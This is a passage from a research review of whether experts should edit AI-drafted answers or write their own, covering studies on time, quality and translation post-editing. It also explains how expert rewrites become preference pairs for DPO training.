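The eye surgeons rated instructing the model as the least demanding method, mentally and physically, although changing a draft this way took them the longest. They rated writing from scratch as the most demanding. One surgeon disliked direct editing because he had to find a place for each new sentence and make it fit the draft's grammar, which the model did for him when he gave it an instruction. Three surgeons did one session on their phones, against the researchers' advice. All three preferred instructing there because moving a cursor and deleting long passages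 was awkward on a small screen.

An evaluator might reasonably accept a slower method if experts find it less tiring, especially when the experts have hundreds of answers to get through. But a method can also feel easier because experts are thinking less about each answer, and a workload questionnaire can't show which is the reason.

The amount of text changed is a poor guide to time or mental effort. Zhang's doctors changed little but noticed no saving. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, editors revised summaries of 100 hospital stays, changing 31.5% of the text in model-written summaries and 44.8% in physician-written ones. But the model's summaries were longer, so editors had more to read, and the total number of characters changed did not differ significantly.

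Estimating the effort in advance is even harder. In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, drafts from the locally run models averaged only 0.09 to 0.20 out of 1 when scored against clinicians' own replies. Taken literally, these scores mean clinicians would have to replace most of each draft. Yet the eye surgeons left more than three quarters of their drafts unchanged. The models and questions were different, but the gap is probably also partly because experts accept many statements they would not have written themselves. If so, comparing drafts with answers written from scratch overstates how much experts will edit.

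### Some experts save far more than others

People differ greatly, which the averages don't show. In *A preliminary study on evaluating Consultation Notes with Post-Editing* (Moramarco, Savkov and colleagues, 2021), three doctors listened to recordings of three mock consultations. After each recording, each doctor wrote part of a consultation note and then edited three ready-made versions. Two came from summarisation models and one from the doctor who held the consultation, but the editors believed all three came from models.

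Editing a model's note was faster than writing in 14 of the 16 cases with recorded times. In those consultations, writing took an average of 3 minutes 34 seconds and editing took 2 minutes 18 seconds, or 36% less. But one doctor saved 61% and another only 7%. The first wrote short notes and corrected only substantial problems, while the second was more meticulous and edited extensively. Both cases in which editing was slower were also from the second doctor.

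These numbers probably make editing look faster than it is. The doctors always wrote their own note first, so they had already decided what the note should contain when they saw the draft. Moramarco and colleagues point out that writing first could also slow a doctor down if the draft followed a different style, but having the content fresh in mind seems likely to matter more. The average also leaves out a case in which editing failed completely. The third doctor found one draft so frustrating that they pasted in their own note instead of editing it, and the results contain no editing times for that doctor's last consultation.

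One of the doctors also worried that editing, even if quicker, was mentally harder than writing because it required reading and judging someone else's note. The surgeons in the cataract study reported that editing was mentally easier. The drafts they edited were much shorter and came from a much better model, which may be enough to explain the disagreement.

Radiologists also differ in whether a model's help saves them time. In *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting*, three radiologists wrote reports with and without a model's help. With it, one was 27% faster, another about 11% faster and the third about 9% slower, but only the 27% change was statistically significant. The average reporting time fell from 114 to 105 seconds, which could have been chance.

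*Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* covers a much larger sample, 23,960 radiograph studies from routine clinical use. Half were interpreted with a model's draft, and documentation was more efficient for those. This is an association, so other differences between the two sets of cases could have contributed. Still, it suggests that some of the small trials failed to find a saving because they had too few people. An evaluator who tests editing on two or three experts could easily get a misleading answer in either direction.

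### The cost of starting again

On long tasks, a good draft can save hours, but a bad one wastes the time spent reviewing it. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) estimated this trade-off in *GDPval* for 220 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals reported taking an average of 404 minutes per task without help. Reviewing a model's work took 109 minutes, based on expert graders' times.

Suppose an expert asks the model once, reviews the result and does the whole task by hand if it isn't good enough. The expected time is

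M + R + (1 − w)H

where M is the time the model takes, R is the review time, H is the time the expert would need without the model, and w is the share of tasks on which graders preferred the model's work to a human professional's.

GPT-4o won only 12.5% of its comparisons. An expert using it would work at 0.87 times the normal speed, because they would still have to do the task themselves after most reviews. GPT-5 won 39.0%, which raises the speed to 1.12 times normal. Both models are now old, so the break-even point is more useful than either result. The method saves time when the win rate w is greater than (M + R)/H, which is about 28% for these tasks.

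This is a calculation, not a timing of experts at work, and it assumes that nobody repairs a flawed draft. That assumption is too pessimistic, because when other experts examined a sample of GPT-5's losing work, they called only about 29% of it bad or catastrophic and judged the rest usable or even better than the human version. If repairing a losing draft took half as long as doing the task by hand, the expert would work about 1.7 times as fast with GPT-5. But the calculation also leaves out the consequences of serious mistakes that the reviewer misses.

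*Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) used recorded times for the same 220 tasks. Including time spent waiting for the model, experts who worked with Claude models took about 23% less time than experts working alone. Their work also seems to have been better, since GLM 5.2, a model with downloadable weights, matched or beat the assisted work only about half as often as it did the unassisted work.

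However, different people did the tasks with and without AI, so the two groups may have differed in speed or skill. The judge was an LLM that agreed with human experts on 23 of 32 comparisons, and if it favoured model-written text, it would also have favoured the AI-assisted work. The experts both prompted the models in a chat window and corrected their output. The 23% saving therefore applies to working with AI in general, and editing a finished draft could save more or less.

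Model drafts saved much more time in *Large language models versus expert clinicians in optimizing Chinese patient education materials*, a study of leaflets on jaw disorders. Across 15 topics, clinicians took an average of 18.5 minutes to rewrite a text themselves and 5.1 minutes to review a model's version, a saving of 72%. The two sets of texts were equally accurate.

Review took 28% as long as writing for the leaflets and 27% as long for the GDPval tasks. For the cataract answers, even reviewing an accepted draft took 40% as long as writing, partly because the surgeons wrote so little. This suggests that drafts save the most time when the expert would otherwise have to write a long text, provided the draft is good enough to keep.

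### Summaries and translations

Editing helped less when people summarised short texts. For *An Exploration of Post-Editing Effectiveness in Text Summarization* (2022), Lai, Smith-Renner and colleagues hired 72 experienced writers to summarise ten news articles or ten Reddit posts each. Some wrote from scratch, and others edited summaries written by a model or a person. The researchers balanced the groups for reading speed.

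For news, editing the model's summaries was somewhat faster than writing from scratch, but neither the difference in speed nor any difference in quality was significant. For Reddit posts, editing the model's summaries was no faster, and raters preferred the summaries written from scratch. Editing the Reddit users' own summaries, which were often poor, took significantly longer than writing new ones.

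Half of the writers who summarised news said they lacked background knowledge, compared with 8% of those who summarised Reddit posts. The drafts may have helped those summarising news understand unfamiliar subjects, such as cricket or British politics. Subject experts already have that knowledge, so they may gain less from a draft.

Results from translation are more favourable. According to *Time Is Effort*, several studies from 2009 to 2013 found that post-editing machine translations could make translators more productive and produce better translations than working from scratch. Lai and colleagues, citing some of the same research, add that post-editing works best when the machine translation is already good, and that long passages can take more mental effort to correct.

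These findings may not carry over fully to answering questions. A translator has to read the source text with or without a draft, and can check the draft against it sentence by sentence. An eye surgeon has only the patient's question and must check the draft against memory, which makes a missing warning harder to notice. The quality comparison is fairer in translation, though, because the source largely determines how long the result should be, so raters are less likely to prefer a post-edit merely because it contains more.

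## Where does the quality advantage come from, and when does it disappear?

An expert rewrite can be better than an answer written from scratch because the draft may already be better than what the expert would have written, or because the expert may improve it. The raters in the cataract study saw only finished answers, most of which were unchanged drafts, so their scores can't separate the quality of the drafts from the effect of the experts' edits.

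### Splitting the advantage in two

Let S be the quality of the expert's from-scratch answer, D the quality of the draft and R the quality of the expert rewrite. Then

R − S = (D − S) + (R − D)

The first bracket is the draft's lead over the expert's own writing, which is negative if the draft is worse. The second is what editing adds. The equation holds for any scores because D cancels out. It is useful because the two parts tend to move in opposite directions as drafts get better. The scores in this example are invented and use a scale from 0 to 100.

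| Invented scores | Weak draft | Middling draft | Strong draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| From-scratch answer (S) | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Draft (D) | 35 | 60 | 85 |
| Expert rewrite (R) | 65 | 76 | 88 |
| Draft's lead (D − S) | −35 | −10 | +15 |
| Added by editing (R − D) | +30 | +16 | +3 |
| Total advantage (R − S) | −5 | +6 | +18 |

The weak draft gains the most from editing but still ends up below the from-scratch answer. The strong draft leads to the best rewrite, although the expert contributes only 3 of the 18 points. An evaluator who knew only the total might credit the expert with all 18.

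*Beyond Human-Only* (Liu, Riley and colleagues, 2024) measured all three quantities for English-to-German and Chinese-to-English translation. Professional translators worked from scratch, while a separate group edited machine translations from a top-ranked and a middle-ranked system in the 2023 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) competition. Expert raters marked the errors in each translation, and the number and severity of these errors determined its score, with lower scores being better. The table below is calculated from the average scores, with the signs reversed so that a positive number means a better score.

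| | Draft's lead | Added by editing | Total advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, top system | +0.49 | +0.32 | +0.81 |
| English–German, middling system | −2.66 | +2.62 | −0.04 |
| Chinese–English, top system | −0.17 | +0.35 | +0.18 |
| Chinese–English, middling system | −1.93 | +1.75 | −0.18 |

Editing improved the middling German drafts about eight times as much as it improved the top system's, but the edited middling drafts were still only about as good as translations from scratch. The top system's edited drafts were significantly better than the from-scratch translations in both language pairs.

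However, this depends heavily on who did the from-scratch work, which is a problem for any study with one human answer per question. Liu and colleagues also had raters score an older human translation of each text, published by WMT. The older German translation scored 2.80, much better than the new one's 3.79 and slightly better than the edited drafts' 2.98. The older English translation scored 5.63, far worse than the new one's 2.05. Compared with the older translations, the top system's unedited draft was worse in German and better in English, the reverse of what the table shows. The gap between the two German translations was also about three times as large as the improvement from editing the top system's drafts.

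### Are drafts already better than what people write?

Some human-written references already scored below model output in 2023. *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) compared four models of the time with references from existing datasets of news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. It reports that the references got lower overall quality scores than all four models, and cites earlier work on news summaries with a similar result.

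Their numbers barely support this. Annotators who had also checked the answers for errors gave the references an average of 3.50 out of 5 and the worst model 3.51. A separate group that rated only overall quality gave the references 3.62, third of five.

The annotators were also crowdworkers, who missed most false statements. In a follow-up experiment on model answers, the crowdworkers marked 4.3% of ordinary answers as factually wrong, while Hosking and colleagues found errors in 20.3% of the ones they checked. When the models were told to sound authoritative, the figures were 2.2% and 24.6%. A confident model answer could therefore outscore a more accurate human one. The references came from existing datasets, so we can infer little from their scores about what a subject expert would write for an evaluator.

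The finding about summaries also holds for newer models. For *References Matter* (2025), three master's students in computational linguistics rated four models' summaries and five human-written ones for each of 48 documents, without knowing which were which. The models' summaries typically scored higher, but GPT-4o's, which got the highest marks for consistency, got the lowest for coherence and relevance.

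Translation offers stronger evidence, because professional translators write the references and trained raters judge them. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) examined WMT competitions in which raters marked errors in both the human references and the machine translations. A human reference ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023. In 2024, the references placed between second and ninth in the three pairs it examined.

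The exception in the earlier years was the 2023 Chinese–English reference, which ranked twelfth of 16. The same translation scored 5.63 in Liu's study, where a new professional translation scored slightly better than the top system. So at least one of these poor rankings was due to a poor reference, and a better translator would have reversed it.

Kim and colleagues also report that between 19% and 87% of reference segments contained at least one error, depending on the language pair. This share depends on how strict the raters are as well as on the translation, so a high share doesn't necessarily mean a poor reference. In the 2022 English–Chinese data, raters found errors in 86% of the reference's segments, but the reference still ranked first.

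WMT chose harder source texts in 2025. Even so, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that the human references were in the winning group for only six of 15 language pairs. A strong model's draft is now often better than a professional translation, but a good translator can still match it in many languages.

Experts still write better answers than models on some tasks. In *PeerCheck* (2026), evaluators compared human and model-written reviews of 40 scientific papers. They rated 67% of the human reviews as high quality, compared with 32% of those a model wrote from an ordinary prompt. Adding keywords and sample reviews to the prompt closed most of this gap, raising the model's share to 60%, though the human reviews were still the most faithful. When model drafts are worse than the experts' own writing, a better prompt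 is probably worth trying before giving up on drafts.

### What does the expert add?

Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, studied what professional writers add to a model's creative writing. They selected paragraphs from publications such as *The New Yorker* and had GPT-4o turn each into a writing instruction. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B answered 1,057 of these instructions between them, writing one paragraph for each. Eighteen writers with formal training in creative writing then edited these responses. The resulting collection is called LAMP, for "Language model Authored, Manually Polished".

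Eight writers had first edited 200 paragraphs and described each problem in their own words. Chakrabarty and colleagues merged their 50 labels into seven categories, which the 18 writers then applied to their 8,035 edits:

- awkward word choice and phrasing (28%)
- poor sentence structure (20%)
- unnecessary exposition, such as explaining what a reader could infer (18%)
- clichés (17%)
- purple prose, lack of specific detail, and inconsistent tense (about 17% together).

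The writers mostly replaced text. Replacements made up 74% of the edits, deletions 18% and insertions only 8%.

Twelve of the writers later ranked three versions of 200 paragraphs: the model's original, a writer's edit and a model's edit. Three writers judged each set, which gave 600 rankings. They did not know how the versions differed, and nobody judged a paragraph they had seen before.

The writer-edited version ranked first 65% of the time. Its average rank was 1.5, compared with 1.99 for the model-edited version and 2.51 for the original. Agreement on the order was moderate, with a Kendall's W of 0.505 (0 means no agreement and 1 means complete agreement).

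The writers improved the drafts, at least in other writers' judgment. But the study had no from-scratch condition, so it measures only R − D. The edited paragraphs could have been better or worse than what the same writers would have written from scratch. The published paragraphs that the instructions were based on might have served as a rough comparison, but the judges did not rank them.

All the judges had also worked on LAMP and learned its seven categories. They may have been unusually sensitive to the faults they had spent weeks removing, so other readers might see a smaller improvement.

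The model's edits achieved about half of the writers' improvement in average rank. In half of the sets, the model rewrote passages that a writer had marked as bad, and in the other half it had to find the bad passages itself. Its average rank was 1.99 in both halves, so having a writer mark the passages didn't help. This suggests that the writers' advantage came mainly from how they rewrote bad passages.

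In one draft, a character's irritation turned into "a strange, disconnected calm". The writer explained the change by saying the noise meant "she wasn't the only one awake at this hour". The model added that the thumping lulled her into a trance.

For factual answers, however, most of the expert's contribution is probably noticing the error. Once someone has told a model that cataract surgery does involve needles, for example, it can easily write the corrected sentence.

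The benefit of editing also depends on the editor. Three of the writers edited the same 50 paragraphs, and one averaged 9.4 edits per paragraph while the others averaged 6.0 and 6.3. More edits don't necessarily make a better rewrite, but an evaluator who hired only one of these writers would get noticeably different rewrites depending on which one they chose.

Editors may also improve a draft more when they don't share the drafter's habits. The human editors in the study by Liu and colleagues changed 68% of the top system's German segments but only 35% of the human translator's, although the human translation had more major errors and a worse score. They suggest that editors overlook errors in human translations because the patterns are familiar. A Gemini model that edited the same texts instead improved the human translation's score from 3.79 to 2.76 and left the top system's score almost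 unchanged. The contrast was weaker for Chinese–English.

This suggests another way to combine the two, in which the expert writes from scratch and a model edits the result. In both language pairs, translations made this way were in the same top group as the human-edited drafts of the top system. However, they cost more if human editing costs about 60% as much as human translation, as Liu and colleagues assume based on industry practice and earlier research.

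### When the draft is too poor to repair

Experts often keep working on a bad draft instead of discarding it and starting again. If they discarded it, they should lose only the time spent reading it, and the rewrite should be no worse than an answer written from scratch. The human editors changed 87% of the middling system's German segments, and their final versions were no better than translations from scratch. For Chinese–English, they were slightly worse.

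Those rewrites might still have been worthwhile if they cost 40% less. But that saving is based on a general assumption, and editing probably takes longer when nearly nine in ten segments need changes.

At some point, repair takes longer than replacement, as it did with the poor Reddit summaries in the study by Lai and colleagues.

A draft can be worse than the expert's own writing and still be usable. In the trial at Kyoto University Hospital, the drafts were worse than what the doctors wrote themselves, but after the doctors edited them, they were better than the doctors' own writing.

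Experiments in which one model edits another's text also show that a capable editor can greatly improve a weak draft. In *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?* (2026), DeepSeek-V3 edited literary translations by the weaker model Qwen2.5-14B. One editing method raised the drafts' scores from about 65 to 83.1 (higher is better), and another raised them to 88.3. When DeepSeek-V3 edited its own much better drafts with the same two methods, the scores reached 87.3 and 89.8. The quality of the draft therefore mattered a good deal with the first method but very little with the second. An expert's sentence-by-sentence editing may be more like the first method, but that is a guess.

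### When the draft is too good to improve

As drafts get better, the expert has less to add, so the rewrite's advantage over the draft shrinks. The rewrite may still be much better than an answer written from scratch, as with the strong draft in the invented example. If the rewrite and the draft are equally good, they can't form a useful preference pair. The expert's approval is still valuable for a reference answer, because the evaluator doesn't know the draft is right until someone qualified has checked it.

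The top WMT systems of 2023 had not reached this point. Human editing raised the share of error-free German segments from about a third to nearly half, but it reduced the number of major errors by only about 4%, compared with 41% for the middling system's drafts. The study compared totals and did not track individual errors, so the editors may have missed most of the major errors, or fixed some and introduced others. In either case, small gains from editing don't prove that a draft has no serious errors.

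Experts may also keep editing when there is little left to fix. For *skLEP* (2025), a set of language tests in Slovak, annotators re-examined 30 machine translations that a native speaker had picked out for correction, and judged that 16 were already accurate. The corrections nearly always improved the text, although one made no real difference and another repeated a word by mistake. In LAMP, even the paragraphs with the highest initial scores averaged 2.4 edits, compared with 10.2 for paragraphs that scored 2 out of 10. LAMP's writers had been hired to edit, which may have made them reluctant to leave a paragraph unchanged.

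Editing can also make a good draft worse. Qwen2.5-14B's edits lowered the scores of DeepSeek-V3's translations by about 10 points. *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) found that models could raise the worst abstracts to about average but often damaged the best.

These editors are models, and experts may do less harm. In the abstracts study, models changed larger stretches of text than human editors did. In the translation study, the editing model was no more likely to change words that the first model had been unsure about, so its edits looked more like general rewriting than targeted correction. An expert can leave good text alone, as the eye surgeons did with three quarters of their drafts. But an expert who knows less about a question than the model that drafted the answer is in much the same position as Qwen.

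### When the task needs a voice or local knowledge

Drafts should help least when a good answer depends on something the model lacks, such as one person's way of writing. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) tested this in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, using passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 well-known authors. Writers from graduate creative writing programmes wrote some, and GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the others. Readers chose between a human and a model passage without knowing which was which.

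When the models had only a prompt, 28 readers with the same training as the writers preferred the human passages. For style, their odds of choosing the model's passage were about a sixth of their odds of choosing the human one, and for quality, about an eighth. But 516 college-educated general readers preferred the models' passages for quality and showed no clear preference on style.

After the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT on an author's complete works, the trained readers now preferred the model's writing too, by odds of about 8 to 1 for style and 1.9 to 1 for quality. General readers preferred it even more strongly.

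If readers can notice an individual voice, it is therefore a reason to avoid drafts from a model that hasn't learned that voice. This is still the situation in most evaluation projects, since few experts have published enough to train a model on. The human writers were also imitating someone else, a disadvantage that an expert writing an ordinary answer would not have. Nobody edited the model's passages, so the experiment doesn't show whether a writer could have restored the voice. The LAMP rankings suggest that editing would have improved the prompted models' passages, but they don't show whether it would have closed the gap.

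In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), people compared researchers' original texts with versions that a model had tried to improve. They tended to find the model's versions clearer and more exciting, but they were split on trustworthiness and authenticity, with some clearly favouring the originals and others strongly preferring the model's versions. Starting from model text may do no harm when an evaluator wants a reference for clear explanation, but it may make the reference much less useful for showing how a particular expert would put it.

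Local knowledge should matter in a similar way, although this is an inference, not a measured result. Suppose a patient asks what to do if her eye hurts on a Sunday after cataract surgery. Without information about the hospital, a model can only suggest calling the clinic or going to an emergency department. The surgeon knows that the clinic is closed on Sundays and which number reaches the eye doctor on call. She would probably start with that number if she wrote the answer from scratch, but with the model's draft in front of her, she might approve the general advice because it looks reasonable.

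Few of the LAMP writers' edits were insertions, which gives some reason to worry that editors may find it easier to fix what is on the page than to add what is missing. However, a paragraph of fiction rarely needs a new fact, so those writers may have had little to add. Giving the model the hospital's own patient leaflet before it drafts the answer would avoid much of the problem.

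## How does a rewrite become a preference label?

A developer can pair an expert's rewrite with the original draft and label the rewrite as preferred, inferring from the edit that the expert thinks it is better. Nobody has to compare the two. Some of Meta's annotators edited the better of two model answers, which gives a ranking of edited over chosen over rejected. That ranking yields three preference pairs, because the edited answer is also preferred to the rejected one.

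Only the label ranking the chosen answer above the rejected one comes from a direct comparison. The label ranking the edited answer above the chosen one is inferred from the edit, and the label ranking it above the rejected one follows from the other two. If the edit made the answer worse, the second label is wrong and the third may be too.

### What the inference assumes about the editor

Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, put the inference into a formula. Let q(y′ | x, y) be the probability that someone who sees answer y to prompt x changes it into y′. Let π_best(y | x) be the probability that an ideal model for this person would give answer y. They assume that

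q(y′ | x, y) / q(y | x, y′) = π_best(y′ | x) / π_best(y | x)

For example, if the ideal model would give the rewrite nine times as often as the draft, then people edit the draft into the rewrite nine times as often as the reverse. The assumption allows for a few edits that make the answer worse.

The formula fails when an edit is easier to make than to undo. An editor who likes a long answer and a short one equally might still cut the long one but would rarely expand the short one. The formula would then imply a preference for short answers that the editor doesn't have.

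Something like this probably happened in *HelpSteer3*, where the edits that ignored the feedback tended to shorten the draft. NVIDIA paired those edits with good edits of the same drafts, so the label depends on a check of the edit rather than on its mere existence. This pairing leaves open whether the bad edit was better or worse than the draft, which is sensible because nobody had judged that. The drawback is that each pair needs two edits.

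Careless edits, such as the correction in skLEP that repeated a word by mistake, are easier for a reviewer to catch than edits that reflect personal taste. An editor who replaces "however" with "but" prefers the new version, but the next editor might change it back. Opposite tastes may partly cancel out across many editors, but a model trained on the edits of only one or two would learn their habits along with their expertise.

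For NADA, Sencar and colleagues used a model's answer as the rejected half of a pair only if an expert had explicitly rated it unacceptable; an edit alone was not enough. This rule excluded 303 prompts for which experts had supplied a different answer without rejecting any of the model's. Other projects could add a similar safeguard with little extra work by having the expert note whether the draft was wrong, incomplete or just not to their taste.

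### How a pair trains a model

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues published in 2023, is a widely used way to train a language model on preference pairs. As Berger and colleagues explain, it builds on the assumption that every answer y to a prompt x has a score r(x, y), and that people prefer answer y_w to answer y_l with probability

σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%.

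The developer wants a model whose answers score highly but which stays close to what it was before training. The best compromise has a known form:

π_best(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here π_ref is the model before training, β sets how strongly to hold the model near it, and Z(x) scales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Solving for the score gives

r(x, y) = β log[π_best(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

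Both answers in a pair have the same prompt, so Z(x) drops out when we subtract one score from the other. Putting the model in training in place of the ideal one then gives the DPO loss, the number that training tries to make small:

L_DPO = −log σ( β log[π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

- x is the prompt.
- y_w is the preferred ("winning") answer, here the expert rewrite.
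- y_l is the rejected ("losing") answer, here the draft.
- π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives to answer y, and θ stands for the parameters that training adjusts.
- π_ref(y | x) is the probability that a frozen copy of the model from before training gives to the same answer.
- β is a positive number that the developer chooses, often 0.1.
- log is the natural logarithm, and σ is the function defined above.

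When training starts, the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. The loss falls as the rewrite gains probability relative to the draft.

An accepted draft gives no pair to learn from because y_w and y_l are the same text, so the two terms in the formula cancel and the loss stays at 0.69. The developer can still use the draft for supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce a given answer.

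### Why the signal concentrates on the edit

A language model produces an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the log-probability of the whole answer is a sum over its tokens:

log π(y | x) = Σ log π(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_t−1)

If the rewrite and the draft begin with the same tokens, those tokens add the same amount to both sums and cancel in the DPO loss. Only the tokens from the first edit onwards affect the loss.

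In the eye-drop example, DPO would train the model to prefer the surgeon's correction to the bad advice about stopping early. It would not train the model on the two opening sentences, which she left alone. With imitation, much of the training would go toward reproducing sentences she hadn't changed.

The cancellation stops at the first edit, even if later sentences are identical, because the model predicts each token from all the text before it. If the first edit changes the opening word, as with "No" and "Yes" in the needle example, nothing cancels. Unchanged sentences after an edit probably still matter less than the edit itself, since their probabilities should be similar in both versions.

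*HelpSteer3* describes what can go wrong without this contrast. NVIDIA trained a model to edit drafts by imitating human edits. The model returned about 30% of drafts unchanged, even when given feedback about clear faults. The researchers suspect that copying was a shortcut, because human editors keep most of a draft's opening tokens and a copy matches all the tokens they keep there. They then trained a reward model (a model that scores answers) to rank good edits above both bad edits and unchanged drafts. After further training guided by those scores, the editing model stopped returning drafts unchanged.

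In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) argue more generally for pairs that differ as little as possible. Two independently written answers differ in length, structure, tone and content, so a model can't learn from the pair which of these made one better. To test this, they had GPT-4 Turbo improve answers by the much smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct while changing as little as possible. For comparison, GPT-4 Turbo also wrote new answers to the same 32,000 prompts. On average, the revisions shared 43% of their tokens with Llama's answers, and the new answers shared 24%.

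Training on the revisions raised Llama's score on a set of hard questions by up to 7.65 points. Training on the new answers raised it by at most 2.45 points, and only when the model was trained to imitate them. All four preference methods tested on those answers lowered the score.

These are the best of 18 checkpoints saved during training, which inflates both results. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues also got the 7.65-point gain with a new training method they had designed. With ordinary DPO, training on the revisions gained only 0.55 points, while training on pairs of Llama's own answers ranked by an LLM judge gained 4.00. On a later version of the test, DPO did about equally well with both kinds of data. So small edits seem to help, but how much depends on the training method.

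The reviser was also a model, and it made other changes besides corrections. In the published example, it corrected a count of the Parisian restaurants in a table from two to three, but it also added a remark about Paris's "iconic status as a culinary capital". A model trained on that pair could learn to count more carefully or to praise Paris. An expert who edits lightly may produce a pair with fewer unrelated differences.

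### The loss fixes only the gap

The DPO loss depends on how far apart the two answers move, not on where either ends up. These invented changes in log-probability all give the same loss when β is 0.1:

| Change for the rewrite | Change for the draft | Gap | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| +5 | −5 | 10 | 0.31 |
| +20 | +10 | 10 | 0.31 |
| −20 | −30 | 10 | 0.31 |

Developers usually hope for the top row. In the middle row, the model has become more likely to repeat the draft's mistake. In the bottom row, it has become less likely to generate either answer, and the loss doesn't determine what it will generate instead.

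Berger and colleagues tracked these changes after training a multilingual model on post-edits with a variant of DPO that aims for a gap of fixed size. For English–German, training with this method alone made both the post-edits and the original machine translations less likely, but the likelihood of the machine translations fell further.

Imitation had the opposite side effect of making the machine translations more likely too, including their mistakes, although the training data did not include them. The researchers attribute both effects to how closely a post-edit resembles its draft, so that changing the likelihood of one tends to change the likelihood of the other in the same direction.

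Training the model by imitation first and then on preferences worked best. Before training, the model gave the post-edit a higher probability than the machine translation in 57.8% of German test pairs. That share rose to 61.7% with imitation alone, 68.3% with preference training alone and 69.9% with both.

The order mattered more for English–Russian, because the untrained model often translated its instructions instead of the text. It scored 65.1 out of 100 on an automatic quality measure. Preference training alone raised the score only to 72.9, since learning to tell a better translation from a worse one does little to teach a model to translate. Imitation raised it to 93.6, and imitation followed by training with a loss that combined both goals raised it to 94.8.

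Misra and colleagues found a similar pattern with simulated users. A Qwen model with hidden style preferences edited summaries by a Llama model. The researchers then trained the Llama model on the edits and measured how much editing its new summaries needed, relative to their length. The figure was 0.95 without training. Imitation lowered it to 0.54, DPO raised it to 1.08, and a loss combining the two lowered it to 0.21.

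They also trained on edits from a simulated user who fixed only some of the faults each time. Imitation then barely helped (0.93), because the model copied answers that still had faults. The combined loss again did best, at 0.36. With emails, though, DPO alone did slightly better than the combination in one setting and much better in the other. Adding imitation is a reasonable default, but a developer should test it.

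### Do models learn what the experts meant?

The writers' edits in LAMP are enough to train a useful judge of writing. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) trained reward models on 1,000 LAMP samples, treating each edited paragraph as better than its draft. The best model was also trained on the 1-to-10 quality scores for each paragraph before and after editing.

This reward model picked the better paragraph in 72.6% of LAMP comparisons it had not seen. GPT-4o, without examples, scored 37.8%, which is worse than guessing. A commercial detector of AI text scored 56.5%, so the reward model must have learned more than how to recognise AI style. But on comparisons judged by ordinary chatbot users, the reward model scored only 51.0%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. It had learned from the edits what trained writers like, and the public may not share those preferences.

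Nine professional writers then tested the reward model's scores on new text. Models trained on LAMP edited 100 model-written drafts, producing 20 versions of each. Three writers ranked each draft alongside its highest-scoring edit and another chosen at random from those that scored no lower than the draft. Individual writers agreed with the reward model's ordering 66% of the time. Agreement was 72.2% when the scores differed by more than a point and 55% when they differed by half a point or less. An evaluator could use the model's ordering when the scores are far apart and send close cases to experts.

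The best-scoring edits had an average rank of 1.58, compared with 2.09 for the random edits and 2.26 for the drafts. But a model wrote all three, so the test doesn't show how accurately the reward model would score an expert's own rewrite.

NADA's results are less encouraging about preference pairs. Sencar and colleagues trained three versions of a small Gemma model. The first used an existing training programme, the second added about 2,800 curated answers to imitate, and the third added about 5,400 preference pairs on top of those. The three senior experts who led the project's teams compared the models' answers to 150 new prompts without knowing which model wrote each one.

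| Comparison | Earlier model better | Later model better | Tie | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing programme, then with curated answers | 14.4% | 51.3% | 19.8% | 14.4% |
| With curated answers, then with preference pairs too | 20.9% | 28.0% | 36.4% | 14.7% |

The curated answers clearly helped, although they made up only about 0.1% of the examples the model learned to imitate. Part of the advantage may come from length, because the improved model's answers averaged 340 words compared with 152, and longer answers won more often. Longer answers may also have won because the experts valued answers that gave context and explained disagreements, which takes space.

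The preference pairs may have helped too, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.166). Both models wrote answers of about the same length, so length can't explain the difference. The experts' agreement on this comparison was barely above chance (Fleiss' kappa = 0.036), and on a quarter of the prompts all three gave different verdicts. With so little agreement, a test on 150 prompts could easily fail to detect a modest improvement.

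The model had little left to learn from the pairs, because an expert wrote the preferred answer in 91% of them and the model had probably already imitated most of those answers. The two answers in many pairs may also have differed in almost everything, because experts replaced seriously flawed drafts instead of correcting them. NADA is therefore a fair test of adding preference pairs to curated answers, but it shows little about pairing a draft with a light edit of it.

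### When rewrites grow old

The label on an old preference pair usually stays correct, because the rewrite is still better than its draft. But a newer model may already write better answers than the rewrite. If the draft rates 6 out of 10, the rewrite 8 and the new model's answer 9, training that makes the rewrite more likely could make the model worse.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues designed two losses for these situations. The first raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected answer. The second lowers both probabilities, but lowers the rejected answer's more. When the preferred answers were GPT-4 Turbo's revisions, and so mostly better than what Llama could write, the first loss improved Llama by 7.65 points, while the second left it 1.05 points worse than before training, even at its best checkpoint. When about 80% of the preferred answers came from weaker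 models, the second loss did better, improving Llama by 2.70 points, compared with 0.80 for the first.

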